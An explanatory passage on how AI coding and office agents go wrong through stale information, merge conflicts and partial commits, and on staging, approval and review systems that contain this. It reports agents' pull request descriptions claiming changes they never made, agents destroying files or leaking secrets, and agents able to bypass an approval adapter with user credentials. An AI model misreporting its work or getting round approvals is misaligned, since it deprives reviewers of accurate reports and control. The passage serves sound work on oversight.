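An agent can make every required update, leave all protected content alone and still create an inconsistency if someone else changes a file after the agent reads it. Suppose a manager asks an agent to write a help page about server logs. The agent reads version 1 of the log policy, which sets a limit of 90 days. While the agent is drafting, a colleague saves version 2, which sets a limit of 30 days. The agent then publishes a page that gives the limit as 90 days. It has relied on a stale read, meaning information that changed after the agent read it. Neither the agent nor the colleague made a mistake in their own file, but the two files are now inconsistent.

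### Conflicts that version control can and cannot detect

Programmers often work on separate copies of a project, called branches, and merge them later. Git, the most common version-control system, merges two branches by comparing both with the latest version they have in common. If only one branch changed a passage, Git keeps that change. If both changed it in different ways, Git reports a textual conflict for whoever is merging the branches to resolve.

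Git combines the two edits without a warning because the help page and the policy are separate files. It would have reported a conflict if the agent had reworded the retention sentence in the policy while the colleague changed its number. Edits that merge as text but contradict each other in meaning are called a semantic conflict.

*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) also describes build conflicts. If one programmer adds a required input to a function while another writes a new call that omits it, Git merges the edits, but in many languages the compiler then reports the faulty call.

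*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example of a conflict that neither Git nor a compiler would catch. Two agents start from the same program, which reads and writes prices directly in a database. Agent A adds a cache, a temporary copy of prices that is faster to read, and makes the existing update function delete the cached copy of any price it changes. Agent B, which cannot see this work, adds a function that changes many prices in the database at once. After the merge, the program can return an old price because B's function does not delete the cached copies.

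| Step | Price in the database | Price in the cache | Price the program returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer looks up the price | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Staff use the new function to cut the price | 80 | 100 | |
| The customer looks again | 80 | 100 | 100 |

Each agent's code works on its own. The error arises because agent A's cache stays correct only if every price change deletes the cached copy, and agent B had no information about the cache.

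### Telling one agent about the other's change

Xia and colleagues tested how often agents cause such failures, and whether information about the other change prevents them. They counted a conflict only when the same test passed with each change alone and failed with both together.

In the simplest tasks, an agent wrote code that used four small functions while a script changed up to four of them. The script renamed the functions, added a required input or changed the type of result. If the agent could not see the new names or inputs, its code failed on every changed function. If it saw the finished edit before starting, its code never failed because of a new name or input, but it averaged 0.13 failures per run when the type of result had changed.

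The researchers also gave the agent a short message describing the other change. They repeated this test on 12 existing functions in Django, a Python framework for building websites, and separately looked for conflicts between real pull requests to Django.

| Changes tested | Without information about the other change | With a message describing it |
|---|---|---|
| Small functions written for the test | 2.50 conflicts per run | 0.04 conflicts per run |
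| Scripted changes to 12 Django functions | Conflicts in 105 of 108 runs | 89 of 108 runs worked |
| 417 pairs of real pull requests | Conflicts in 1 of 834 runs | Not tested |

In one Django task, the script renamed phone2numeric, a function that converts letters in phone numbers to digits. The agent wrote a function that removed spaces and hyphens and then called phone2numeric. Its code passed on its own and merged without a textual conflict, but the combined program crashed because the old name no longer existed. A more capable model would probably do no better without the message, because the agent's copy of the code didn't show the new name. Some of the failures that remained with the message were textual conflicts, which arose when the agent edited the same function as the script.

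The rate of 105 in 108 is high because the researchers deliberately chose changes that would break existing calls and told the agent to use the affected functions. The rate of 1 in 834 is probably too low for agents working in parallel, because developers had already reviewed the real pull requests and may have made them compatible. The researchers had also kept only pairs that merged without a textual conflict. Neither figure measures how often parallel agents conflict before anyone reviews their work.

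The renamed functions and new required inputs cause an error as soon as the affected code runs, whereas the price cache returns a wrong number without any error. The messages were also complete and accurate because the researchers generated them from the script. An agent halfway through its own work might only be able to share a plan or an unfinished edit.

The first results for the real pull requests had wrongly suggested many more conflicts. The researchers had tested each change alone on only its own task's tests, but had tested the merged code on both tasks' tests. A change that broke the other task's tests by itself therefore looked like a conflict between the two changes. The distinction matters when testing merged work because a single faulty change needs a different fix from two sound changes that clash.

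### Textual conflicts between agents' pull requests

Agents often work on the same project at the same time. Xu and colleagues examined 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents made to public projects, using data from December 2024 to July 2025. Of these, 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent-written pull request in the same repository.

In July 2026, the researchers reported using Git to try to merge 747 pairs of these simultaneous pull requests, 716 of which they could test. Git reported textual conflicts in 119 (19.8%) of the 601 pairs in which both pull requests came from the same agent, such as Codex, and in 48 (41.7%) of the 115 pairs from different agents. In about 42% of the conflict reports, either one pull request had deleted a file that the other had edited, or both had created the same file with different contents.

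The researchers did not compile or run the merged code, so they did not measure build or semantic conflicts. Any number of the pairs that merged cleanly could have problems like the one with the price cache.

It is also unclear whether using different agents causes more conflicts. A follow-up paper, *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026), compared same-agent and different-agent pairs within the same 60 repositories. The conflict rates were 28.3% for same-agent pairs and 43.3% for different-agent pairs, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.078). The researchers no longer treat the gap as evidence that mixing agents causes conflicts.

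The follow-up also found that 79 of the 167 textual conflicts (47.3%) were between pull requests that had edited none of the same files. This can happen when the two start from different versions of the project. Suppose agent A starts from this week's version, in which a programmer has rewritten the log clean-up script, and edits only the FAQ. Agent B starts from last month's version and edits the old script. Git compares both branches with last month's version, the latest they share, and reports a conflict because the script has changed in both.

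To check this explanation, the researchers tried to rebuild each pair of changes on a shared starting version. They succeeded for 48 of the 79 pairs, and all 48 then merged cleanly. A tool that warns only when two agents edit the same file would therefore miss almost half of these conflicts. Trying the merge is a better test. In the researchers' records, it took a median of 0.02 seconds on a local copy, which is fast enough to check every pair. However, a clean merge doesn't show that the program works.

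### Automatic merging and identical copies

Some systems merge edits automatically and never report a conflict. In *CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025), up to five agents write a program together in a shared document based on a conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT). A CRDT puts all edits into one agreed order, so every copy ends up identical even if the edits arrive in different orders. If two agents insert text at the same place, the system keeps both insertions.

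This guarantees that everyone has the same text, but the text can still contradict itself. If one agent adds "We keep logs for 30 days" to a page while another adds "We keep logs for 90 days", every reader sees both sentences.

Pugachev ran the system 600 times, half of them with agents working in parallel, and had no merge failures. But a manual inspection of 60 runs found semantic conflicts, such as two declarations of the same item or values of incompatible types. The system usually passed edits between agents within a fraction of a second, so fast updates were apparently not enough to prevent these conflicts.

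Pugachev estimates a conflict rate of 5% to 10%, but also gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, which cannot average to 10% or less. The inspection shows that automatic merging can leave semantic conflicts, but it does not provide a usable estimate of how often.

### Stale information in an agent's own context

An agent can also miss a change to a file it has already read. A language model works from its context, the text it receives at each step, which includes the results of earlier file reads. Those results do not change when the file does.

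*When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) gives the example of an agent that maintains an online shop's code. The agent reads a settings file in which free shipping starts at 100. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50. When a user asks whether an order of 60 qualifies, the agent answers no, because its context still contains the old number.

The researchers' system, Concord, keeps an agent's context up to date in three steps:

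1. When the agent reads a file, Concord records which lines it read and computes a fingerprint of the file's contents.
2. When an edit changes the fingerprint, Concord finds every earlier reading that overlaps the changed lines.
3. If the change is small, Concord replaces the old text in the agent's context. If it is large, Concord removes the old text and tells the agent to read the file again.

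Liu and colleagues tested Concord on 40 questions that required facts from one or more documents. They put a false fact in a file, let the agent read the file, then immediately restored the correct version. An agent that relied on its first reading would usually give the wrong answer. They compared giving the agent no warning, alerting it that a file had changed, and refusing its answer until it had looked at the exact changes.

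| Correct answers out of 40 | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| Alert naming the changed file | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| Agent must view the changes | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Concord | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Files never changed | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Alerts helped mainly when the agent reread the file. With GLM 5.2, the agent was right in 17 of the 18 cases where it reread a file after the alert, but in only 6 of the other 22. Making the agent view the changes worked better but took more steps. Across the three models, Concord used 46.4% fewer tokens than that method.

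The perfect scores come from a small test designed around the problem Concord solves. The agents only searched and read local files to answer questions, so the test does not show whether Concord improves their edits. The version tested detects only changes made through one editing tool, so it would miss a colleague's change to the log policy made in an ordinary text editor.

Concord also does not correct conclusions that an agent has already drawn from old information. Suppose an agent reads that the company keeps logs for 90 days and writes in its plan that the quarterly audit needs no change. If someone then cuts the retention period to 30 days, Concord would probably treat this as a small change and replace the number in the agent's context. The plan would still contain the old conclusion, and the agent might have no reason to reconsider it.

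### Search results that mix two versions

Rereading a file does not help if the tool that supplies the information is only partly up to date. Code search tools often read text from the current files but take the list of function calls from an index they built earlier. For a short time after an edit, their results can combine the new text with the old list.

Shi (2026), in *Revision-Consistent Code Context for Agents That Edit Their Environment*, calls this mixed-revision context. Suppose a programmer renames get_retention to read_retention and updates the call in delete_old_logs. A search could then return the new text of delete_old_logs, which calls read_retention, together with an old record of it calling get_retention. This combination never existed in the project. An agent might waste time looking for a broken call, or write a fix for a problem that isn't there.

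An entirely old answer is less misleading than one that combines old and new material, because its parts agree and the agent can ask again later. Shi's tool, Codetrip, therefore never mixes versions. It prepares the new text and index separately and makes them available together, as a database transaction does with a group of changes. Until the new version is ready, Shi's rule allows a tool to answer from the complete old version, wait, or report that no answer is available.

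Shi compared Codetrip with a method that always used the current text. Each went through 150 trials with five kinds of edit, such as renaming or deleting a function. The current-text method gave one mixed answer and one invalid answer, both less than a millisecond after the edit, while Codetrip gave neither. A difference of two in 150 could easily be due to chance, so the comparison mainly confirms that the problem can occur and that Codetrip behaved as intended.

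In a separate test of a renamed function, two other tools gave at least one mixed answer in all 30 of their trials, while Codetrip gave none. One of the two, codebase-memory-mcp, has an index that users must rebuild by hand, and Shi queried it before doing so. All three tools eventually gave correct answers, so a test of only the final state would have missed the mixed ones.

Codetrip typically took between 0.75 and 1.2 seconds after an edit to return a complete new answer, depending on the kind of edit. That includes the time any tool would need to update its index, so the extra delay from keeping versions separate is unknown. The trials queried the tools immediately after each edit, which makes mixed answers more likely than in normal work. Shi developed both Codetrip and the tests, and all the code was in Go, so independent tests on other languages would be useful.

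### An outdated wiki page at Amazon

Old information can also cause problems long after the change that made it wrong. In March 2026, Amazon said that one recent incident in its online shop involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon did not identify the page or describe the advice.

Someone reading an old wiki page might notice its date or an obsolete name. An AI tool can leave out those clues and present the information as current, so an outdated page may become more dangerous when people stop reading it themselves.

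Amazon published its statement in response to a Financial Times report that gave AI a larger role in Amazon's outages. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), the newspaper had seen a briefing note for an engineering meeting. The note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed AI-assisted changes among the factors. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that the Financial Times reported that someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

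The Financial Times also reported a new approval rule at Amazon. According to *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026), a senior vice president there reportedly wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes.

Amazon denied introducing such a rule. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. It blamed that one incident on a user error that its systems had allowed to spread too far, and said the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims.

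The two accounts may disagree partly because they cover different periods. The briefing note reportedly described several months of incidents, while Amazon's statement concerned outages over one week. The difference in periods does not resolve the dispute about the approval rule, on which the accounts directly contradict each other. Amazon's own account is enough to show that advice based on an old document contributed to an incident, but not how much of the damage the advice caused.

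### Checking a policy's version before using it

An agent can avoid some of these errors by checking that a policy is current before applying it. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, describe such a check in a working system that verifies the identity of consumer credit applicants. The procedure looks for policies that a person has approved and that are in force that day. It selects the newest, confirms that nobody has altered the file, and records which version the agent used. If no policy qualifies, a person handles the case.

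The dates matter because the newest policy may not be in force yet. Suppose the company approves its 30-day log policy in June but does not apply it until 1 July. An agent that answers a customer on 28 June should still say that logs are kept for 90 days.

Requiring a person to approve each new version keeps faulty policies out of the system, but it also delays correct ones. In the credit system, the compliance team dropped an additional identity check for applicants above a certain credit score. While the new policy waited in the system for approval, the agent kept running the check on these applicants. An internal audit found the problem, which the system's own monitoring had missed. Checking for the latest approved version would not have caught it either, because the old policy was still the latest approved one.

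Guda and colleagues propose treating a policy as possibly out of date when a new version is awaiting approval. The system would then send affected cases to a person instead of deciding them under the current version. The authors report no test of this rule, and their evidence comes from a single company whose records are confidential. The rule would also slow some decisions, because cases sent to a person can take up to a week, while the system settles about four in five cases on the same day.

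## Staging, previewing and committing a set of changes together

A complete set of correct updates can still do harm if only some take effect. Suppose an agent changes the server's log retention setting from 90 days to 30 but crashes before updating the policy, the FAQ and the contract template. That night the server deletes every log between 31 and 90 days old, while the documents still promise to keep them.

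Databases prevent this with transactions. *Transactions*, a page in the PostgreSQL database manual, describes a transaction as several steps bundled into one all-or-nothing operation. If a failure stops the operation from finishing, none of its steps affects the database. Its intermediate states are never visible to other transactions. This all-or-nothing property is called atomicity. Committing a transaction makes all its changes take effect, and rolling it back discards them.

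| What happens | Server setting | Policy, FAQ and contract template | Audits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash halfway, no transaction | 30 days | 90 days | Quarterly | The server deletes logs that the company promised to keep |
| Crash halfway, with a transaction | 90 days | 90 days | Quarterly | Nothing changes, and the agent can try again |
| Atomic commit without the audit procedure | 30 days | 30 days | Quarterly | Auditors cannot find most of the quarter's logs |
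| Atomic commit of all five updates | 30 days | 30 days | Monthly | Consistent |

In the third row, the database would report success because it applied every change it received. Atomicity does not cover changes that the agent left out of the set.

A further check before the commit could catch some omissions. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines a transaction for agents that commits only if it meets the conditions of the task and preserves certain rules about meaning. If the company had already written down its rule linking log retention to the length of audits, the set of changes that left out the audit procedure would break that rule and would not commit.

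A database transaction also covers only what is in the database, and the company keeps its policy, server settings and contracts in different systems. Several recent designs for agents are therefore meant to provide similar protection by staging changes.

### A staged edit, step by step

Staging means holding proposed changes apart from the live files until someone accepts them. For the log policy, it could work as follows:

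1. **Copy.** The system gives the agent a working copy of the files. It also records a hash, or fingerprint, of each file's contents.
2. **Edit.** The agent changes the copy. Customers still see the old FAQ, which is still correct because the server still keeps logs for 90 days.
3. **Compare.** The system lists the differences between the copy and the originals.
4. **Check.** It runs any tests and consistency rules. It also computes the hashes of the live files again to find out whether anyone has changed them in the meantime.
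5. **Accept or discard.** If the reviewer accepts the changes, the system puts them into the live files. Otherwise it deletes the copy, and there is nothing to repair.

The reviewer still sees only what the agent changed. Staging also does not guarantee atomicity. If the system replaces the live files one by one in step 5, a crash can leave some of them out of date. One remedy is to store the complete new version beside the old one and then switch a single pointer to it. Git does this when it makes a commit, but only for the files in one repository.

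### Staging office files

Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *StagedWorkspace*, present a staging system for office files. Agents often search text extracted from a spreadsheet or PDF but edit the original, so they can end up working with two versions of the same file. StagedWorkspace gives an agent three linked views:

- The native files are the originals, with their formulas and layout. The agent edits and submits these.
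- The parsed text is a searchable extract. Each part carries the hash of the file version it came from.
- The differences show how the current files differ from those the agent started with.

When the agent changes a cell in a budget workbook, the workbook's hash changes too. The parsed text still contains the old number until the system extracts the text again, so the system labels it stale.

Office files are harder to compare than code, because a slide deck is not a list of lines. StagedWorkspace therefore previews each format differently, showing changed lines in text files, changed rows and cells in spreadsheets, and changed slides in presentations. For a file it cannot compare, it shows previews from before and after the edit.

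The system also records each proposed change in a journal, along with the file's hash at the time of the edit. If someone else has since changed the accepted version of that file, the system sets the edit aside for the agent or a reviewer to reconcile. Otherwise, once the edit passes its checks and is accepted, the system commits it to the accepted files in a transaction.

StagedWorkspace undoes a commit by applying inverse patches. If the original patch replaced "90 days" with "30 days" in one sentence, the inverse restores "90 days". Unlike restoring an old copy of the whole document, this can preserve later edits to other sentences. But if someone has since rewritten the same sentence, the inverse may no longer apply.

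Hua and colleagues describe the commit, the conflict check and the undo function but report no tests of them. They did test whether agents did better work when able to inspect their changes before submitting. The test used 57 file-editing tasks in consulting, banking and law. Scores are the average percentage of grading criteria met.

| Model | Differences hidden | Differences visible |
|---|---|---|
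| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.6 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.9 | 49.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 48.1 | 51.9 |

All three models improved, but the paper gives no margin of error for these gains. Its other comparisons on the same benchmark used many more tasks and still had margins of about three to six points, so the gains for Gemini and Nano could easily be due to chance.

The researchers also found that agents did better with both native files and parsed text than with only one of them. Having both raised accuracy on questions about US Treasury bulletins by 8.3 to 12.1 points over native files alone, and raised scores on the professional tasks by 4.7 to 9.2 points over parsed text alone. No group of agents had both views without the version labels, so the results don't show how much the labels helped. The study also had no human reviewers, so it is unclear whether the previews help people find mistakes.

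### Letting only the user commit

In StagedWorkspace, the agent works in a special workspace. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) builds staging into the file system, the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files. The resulting system, YoloFS, is named after the "YOLO mode" in which users let an agent act without asking permission.

The researchers first studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Of the reports that showed whether the user could recover the data, 40% described permanent loss of some or all of it. One problem was that agents ask for permission by showing the user a command, which may reveal little about its effects. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine whatever the script does.

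With YoloFS, an agent can run such a command without changing the real files. The file system stages every write, deletion and renaming, and shows the agent what changed. It also saves a snapshot after each command, so the agent can return to an earlier state. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and commits or discards them. The file system rejects any attempt by the agent to commit its own work.

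Zhong and colleagues tested this on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. In one, a code formatter also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight.

In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. One script copied source code to a deployment folder and then deleted the original, which the agent treated as normal. The real files were still intact, so a user could have rejected the changes. But no users took part, so the study does not show how many would have noticed. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made the lists of changes much easier to check than those from a large project.

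The researchers also ran 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting a file. A script approved every permission request.

| | Tasks completed | Permission requests per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |

YoloFS roughly halved the interruptions for Claude Code, although Codex had equally few without it. The count excludes the final review of the staged changes, and YoloFS moves much of the user's work to that review.

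After the user accepts the changes, YoloFS applies them one path at a time. In one test, this took about 3.5 seconds for more than 100,000 files. The paper does not report what happens if the computer crashes partway through, so it does not establish that the commit is atomic.

### Holding back messages as well as edits

Staging files would not stop an agent from emailing customers about the 30-day limit before anyone had approved it. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, present a system that holds back both. Cordon applies file changes to a private copy and puts messages, payments and other outside actions in an outbox. It treats everything the agent does for one task as a single transaction, which must meet the following condition:

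commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D).

This means that transaction T can commit only if three things are true. For the log policy, they are:

- The set is valid under the current constraints Cₜ, which are the user's request, the authority given to the agent and the company's rules. If the rules require a lawyer to approve the new contract clause, the set is not valid until one does.
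- The outside effects E are still staged. Here, the email to customers is still in the outbox.
- The system can reverse the agent's writes W and deletions D. It can restore the old policy, FAQ and other files.

If the lawyer rejects the clause, Cordon can discard the edits and the email together, because the agent has not sent it yet.

Checking the whole set can also reveal problems that don't show up in any single step. In the researchers' example, an agent investigating a fault reads logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them and prepares a message for a Slack channel. Reading logs and notifying colleagues are both normal, but together they could leak the key. Cordon records which results the agent used to produce each message, so it can block the message even if the key no longer appears in it verbatim.

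The researchers tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each ended in a harmful action, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files. Without protection, the agent carried out all 45 actions. Cordon stopped all of them, while versions of existing defences, such as sandboxes and output filters, stopped 14 before they took effect, detected 5 afterwards and missed 26.

This comparison probably favours Cordon. The researchers built the workflows around the kinds of risk its rules cover. They also tested each workflow against only one type of existing defence, whereas a company might use several together. On ordinary tasks from two other benchmarks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it, so the checks did not seem to block much legitimate work.

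Cordon also reversed failed edits more completely than Git. In each of 15 trials, an agent made a bad change, the system undid it, and a program checked whether work could continue.

| Method | Median time to undo | Median differences left behind | Work could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

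A Git reset leaves new files in place if Git was not tracking them. Cleaning removes them, but it did not repair a change to file permissions.

None of these tests measured whether Cordon catches missed updates. Its built-in rules mainly concern secrets, authority and recovery, so it would probably commit the new log policy without an update to the audit procedure unless the company added a rule about audits.

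### Effects that nobody can undo

Cordon cannot recall the email after releasing it to customers. The company could send a correction, but some customers will already have read the first message and perhaps downloaded their old logs because of it. Similarly, a refund returns the money from a mistaken payment, but it is a second payment, and the original recipient may have to agree to it. Database researchers call such a second action compensation. It repairs some of the consequences without restoring the earlier state.

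*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, explains that such effects often cannot literally be undone because they are outside the agent's control. Only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any way to roll back an agent's actions. *Atomix* (2026) notes that compensation cannot stop an email that has already been sent. Its system therefore separates running a tool from releasing the tool's effects, as Cordon does with its outbox.

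An outbox delays the problem but cannot remove it, because Cordon still has to update the files and send the email in separate steps. A crash between them may leave it unclear whether the email went out. Resending it could give customers two copies, but not resending it could leave them uninformed. If the email service accepts an idempotency key, a unique label for each request, it can recognize the second request as a repeat and ignore it. Otherwise, Cordon is designed to leave the email for review instead of resending it. Chen and colleagues describe this procedure but report no results from crashes between the two steps.

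Some changes look reversible but have irreversible effects. An inverse patch that restores log_retention_days from 30 to 90 cannot bring back the logs that the server deleted overnight. A safe order would be to commit the documents and the setting together, shortly before the policy takes effect, and to have the nightly job move old logs into a holding area for a week before deleting them. The company would then have a week to reverse the whole change.

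### Tying an approval to what the reviewer saw

An agent may commit a different version of a change from the one a person approved. Suppose a lawyer approves a contract clause that promises to keep logs for 30 days, with an exception for legal disputes. The agent then shortens the clause to improve the wording and accidentally removes the exception. A record that the lawyer approved "the contract update" would not show that the committed clause was different.

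Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, propose a more specific record. It includes a hash of the approved document, a fixed copy of the evidence the reviewer saw, and the version of the rules on who must approve what. Just before the irreversible step, a separate program called an adapter checks four conditions:

1. The steps that the agent took include the approval required for this action.
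2. The reviewer decided under the same version of the rules, and the same state of the approval records, that the system fixed when the transaction began.
3. The document has the same hash as the approved one. If the reviewer edited it, the record contains hashes of the version before the edit, the edit itself and the version after it.
4. If the system reused an earlier approval or approved the action automatically, it met the rules for doing so.

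The agent's change to the clause would alter the hash, so the adapter would refuse to publish it and send it for another review.

If the evidence changes, the system cannot reuse the approval for a later transaction, but the four conditions do not include checking that the evidence is still current when the adapter acts. If, after the lawyer's review, a colleague changed the log policy to 45 days, the contract would still match its approved hash. The company could prevent this by approving the policy and the contract as one document, so that a change to either would alter the hash.

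The design also depends on only the adapter holding the key for publishing contracts. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that coding agents typically run commands with access to the user's own credentials, which would let an agent publish without going through the adapter.

The researchers tested the system's record-keeping but have not tried the system in a working company. They generated 999 plans of agents' steps, some with a missing or wrong approval, and the program that checks the plans classified all of them correctly. They also reconstructed approval records from 271,035 past decisions about code, translations and writing suggestions, and the reconstructed hash matched wherever the data included the finished item. These tests do not show that the system resists attempts to bypass it or that reviewers make better decisions.

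The past decisions show that approving items automatically to save time is risky. For translations, the researchers tried reusing approvals for identical passages, then added a rule that approved short, low-risk passages. The rule let the system skip another 8.2% of all reviews, but about 63% of its decisions differed from those of the human reviewers. An approval made this way could be wrong even if its record was complete and valid.

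### Previews in infrastructure tools

Engineers who manage cloud servers have long used dry runs, in which a program works out what it would do and shows the result without doing it. A common tool for this is Terraform, made by HashiCorp. Engineers describe the servers and settings they want in configuration files, and Terraform changes the real ones to match. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, it prepares a plan in three steps:

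1. It reads the current state of the servers and other resources.
2. It compares them with the configuration files.
3. It lists the actions that would make them match.

If the company managed its log setting this way, the plan would show a change from 90 to 30, which an engineer could approve and have Terraform apply. Unlike a staged document, which already contains the finished text, a plan is a prediction about a live system, and that system can change before anyone applies the plan.

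HashiCorp distinguishes between speculative and saved plans. A speculative plan is only for inspection, so the engineer needs a new plan before applying the change. HashiCorp advises checking the new plan too, because other changes in the meantime may have altered the outcome. If the engineer saves a plan, they can apply exactly that plan later.

Terraform checks whether a saved plan is stale before applying it. A reply in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, explains that Terraform gives each new version of its records a higher serial number and includes the current number in the plan when it creates it. If the number has changed by the time someone tries to apply the plan, Terraform rejects the plan. Another thread, *Showing what has changed on stale plan*, adds that this can happen even when nothing relevant has changed, because Terraform compares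 versions of the records without evaluating the differences between them.

The check can also miss a change. If someone edits a server by hand, Terraform's records do not change until Terraform next updates them, so the saved plan can still pass. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025) notes that Terraform's approach assumes nobody changes the infrastructure outside Terraform. The checks in StagedWorkspace and Guarded Commits can also miss changes, because each compares only certain things.

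| Check | What it compares | A change it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| StagedWorkspace, before accepting an edit | The hash of the edited file | A change to the policy on which an edit to the FAQ relied |
| Guarded Commits, before an irreversible action | The hash of the approved document, and the version of the approval rules | A change to the evidence after the review |
| Terraform, before applying a saved plan | The version of Terraform's own records | A change that someone made by hand on the server |

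Amazon's cloud service, AWS, uses a blunter rule in its CloudFormation tool. Engineers can prepare a set of changes to a group of resources and preview the effects before carrying them out, as described in AWS's *Update CloudFormation stacks using change sets*. When they execute one set, CloudFormation deletes every other set prepared for that group because, according to AWS's *ExecuteChangeSet*, those sets are no longer valid. This may discard a set that would still have worked, but it prevents anyone from applying one based on the state before the update.

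A fresh plan can also be incomplete if an engineer limits what Terraform examines. One option skips reading the current state of the servers, which saves time but ignores changes made outside Terraform. Another restricts the plan to chosen resources and their dependencies. HashiCorp recommends this only in exceptional cases, because the rest of the system can drift from its configuration unnoticed. An engineer who targeted only the log server could miss a backup server that needed the same new limit.

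Terraform does not apply an approved plan atomically. If one action fails, Terraform does not reverse the completed ones, so the engineer has to fix the problem and make a new plan. A report of success can also be wrong. *RIVA* (2026), which uses agents to detect differences between real servers and their configuration, describes how a cloud provider's error could leave a new server without its intended security settings while Terraform reports that everything worked. After changing the retention period, the company should therefore read the setting back from the server.

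## Stating the scope of a change and explaining it to a reviewer

Staging lets a reviewer reject a change before it does harm, but the reviewer still has to judge whether the change is complete. Suppose an agent has staged correct edits to the log policy, the server setting and the FAQ, but none to the audit procedure. The list of differences would look the same if the agent had never opened the procedure, if it had read the procedure and wrongly left it alone, or if the company had no such procedure.

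Programmers had this difficulty before agents wrote code. *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice* (de la Vara, Borg and colleagues, 2016) reports that software engineers in a study by Tao and colleagues found it hard to determine whether a change was complete and how it affected other components. A clearer diff would not solve this, because the missing information is about items the diff does not include.

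### A change statement for the log policy

A written statement can supply some of that information. To judge whether the three edits are right, the reviewer needs the reason for each one. To judge whether they are enough, the reviewer needs to know which other items the agent examined, why it left them alone, and which items it never opened. The results of any checks help to confirm or correct the agent's judgement. Some decisions also need the authority of a particular person, so the statement has to name that person and the question. For the hypothetical company, it could look like this:

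| Part of the statement | Entry |
|---|---|
| Changed | Log policy: 90 days to 30, as requested. Server setting: 90 to 30, because it puts the policy into effect. FAQ: "about three months" to "30 days", because it describes the policy to customers. |
| Examined and left alone | Invoice terms: the 90 days is a payment deadline. Nightly job: it starts the deletion and works the same for any retention period. |
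| Not examined | Signed contracts, which the agent cannot open. The backup server. 1,200 scanned documents that the search tool cannot read. |
| Checks | The server setting matches the policy. On a test server, the nightly job deleted a 31-day-old log and kept a 29-day-old one. Searches for "90 days", "three months", "quarter" and "log retention" covered the other 8,800 documents. |
| Decisions needed | Head of audit: should auditors review logs monthly, or copy them monthly and keep the quarterly review? Lawyer: may the contract template promise 30 days? Lawyer: how will the company keep logs for customers whose signed contracts promise 90? Apply nothing until both have answered. |

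The agent flags the contract template instead of editing it, because changing a promise to customers needs a lawyer's approval. Changing the template wouldn't change the contracts customers have already signed, so the new server setting has to wait, even though the edit is correct. The policy and FAQ edits also have to wait, because they would be wrong while the server still keeps logs for 90 days. A reviewer looking at the diff would see only one line changing from 90 to 30.

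Listing the items left unchanged, with reasons, lets the reviewer challenge those decisions. If the agent had listed the audit procedure as unchanged with the reason "contains no retention period", an auditor would probably have spotted the mistake.

The agent is a poor source for the list of unexamined items, since the agents Smyth and colleagues tested often failed to report unread files. A program can produce this list more reliably by comparing the files in the store with a record of the files the agent opened. In a store of 10,000 documents, the list may contain thousands of names, in which case the search terms are more useful. A reviewer who notices that "quarter" is not among them can ask for another search.

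### When the description and the change disagree

Agents already write a simpler kind of statement, the pull request description. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared 23,247 of these descriptions with the code. The pull requests came from five agents, and maintainers of public projects had already accepted or closed them.

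Each pull request received a similarity score from 0 to 1. The score depends on whether the description's length suits the amount of changed code (30% of the weight), whether the change includes the types of file the description mentions, such as tests (40%), and whether the wording suits the type of task (30%). Scores below 0.61 counted as serious mismatches, and 406 pull requests (1.7%) fell in that range.

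The true rate is probably somewhat higher. Two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand. The score detected 54.8% of the serious mismatches they found, and 74.2% of its warnings were correct. If these figures held for the full set, about 2.4% of the pull requests would have a serious mismatch. This is a rough estimate because the 600 were not a simple random sample.

The researchers then sorted 432 partial or serious mismatches into eight types. In 45.4% of them, the description claimed changes the agent had not made. In 22.0% it left out significant changes, and in 18.8% it contained generic or placeholder text. A false claim that the FAQ is up to date would hide a missed update, and a description that leaves out changes could hide over-editing. A reviewer can catch both by comparing the description with the list of differences.

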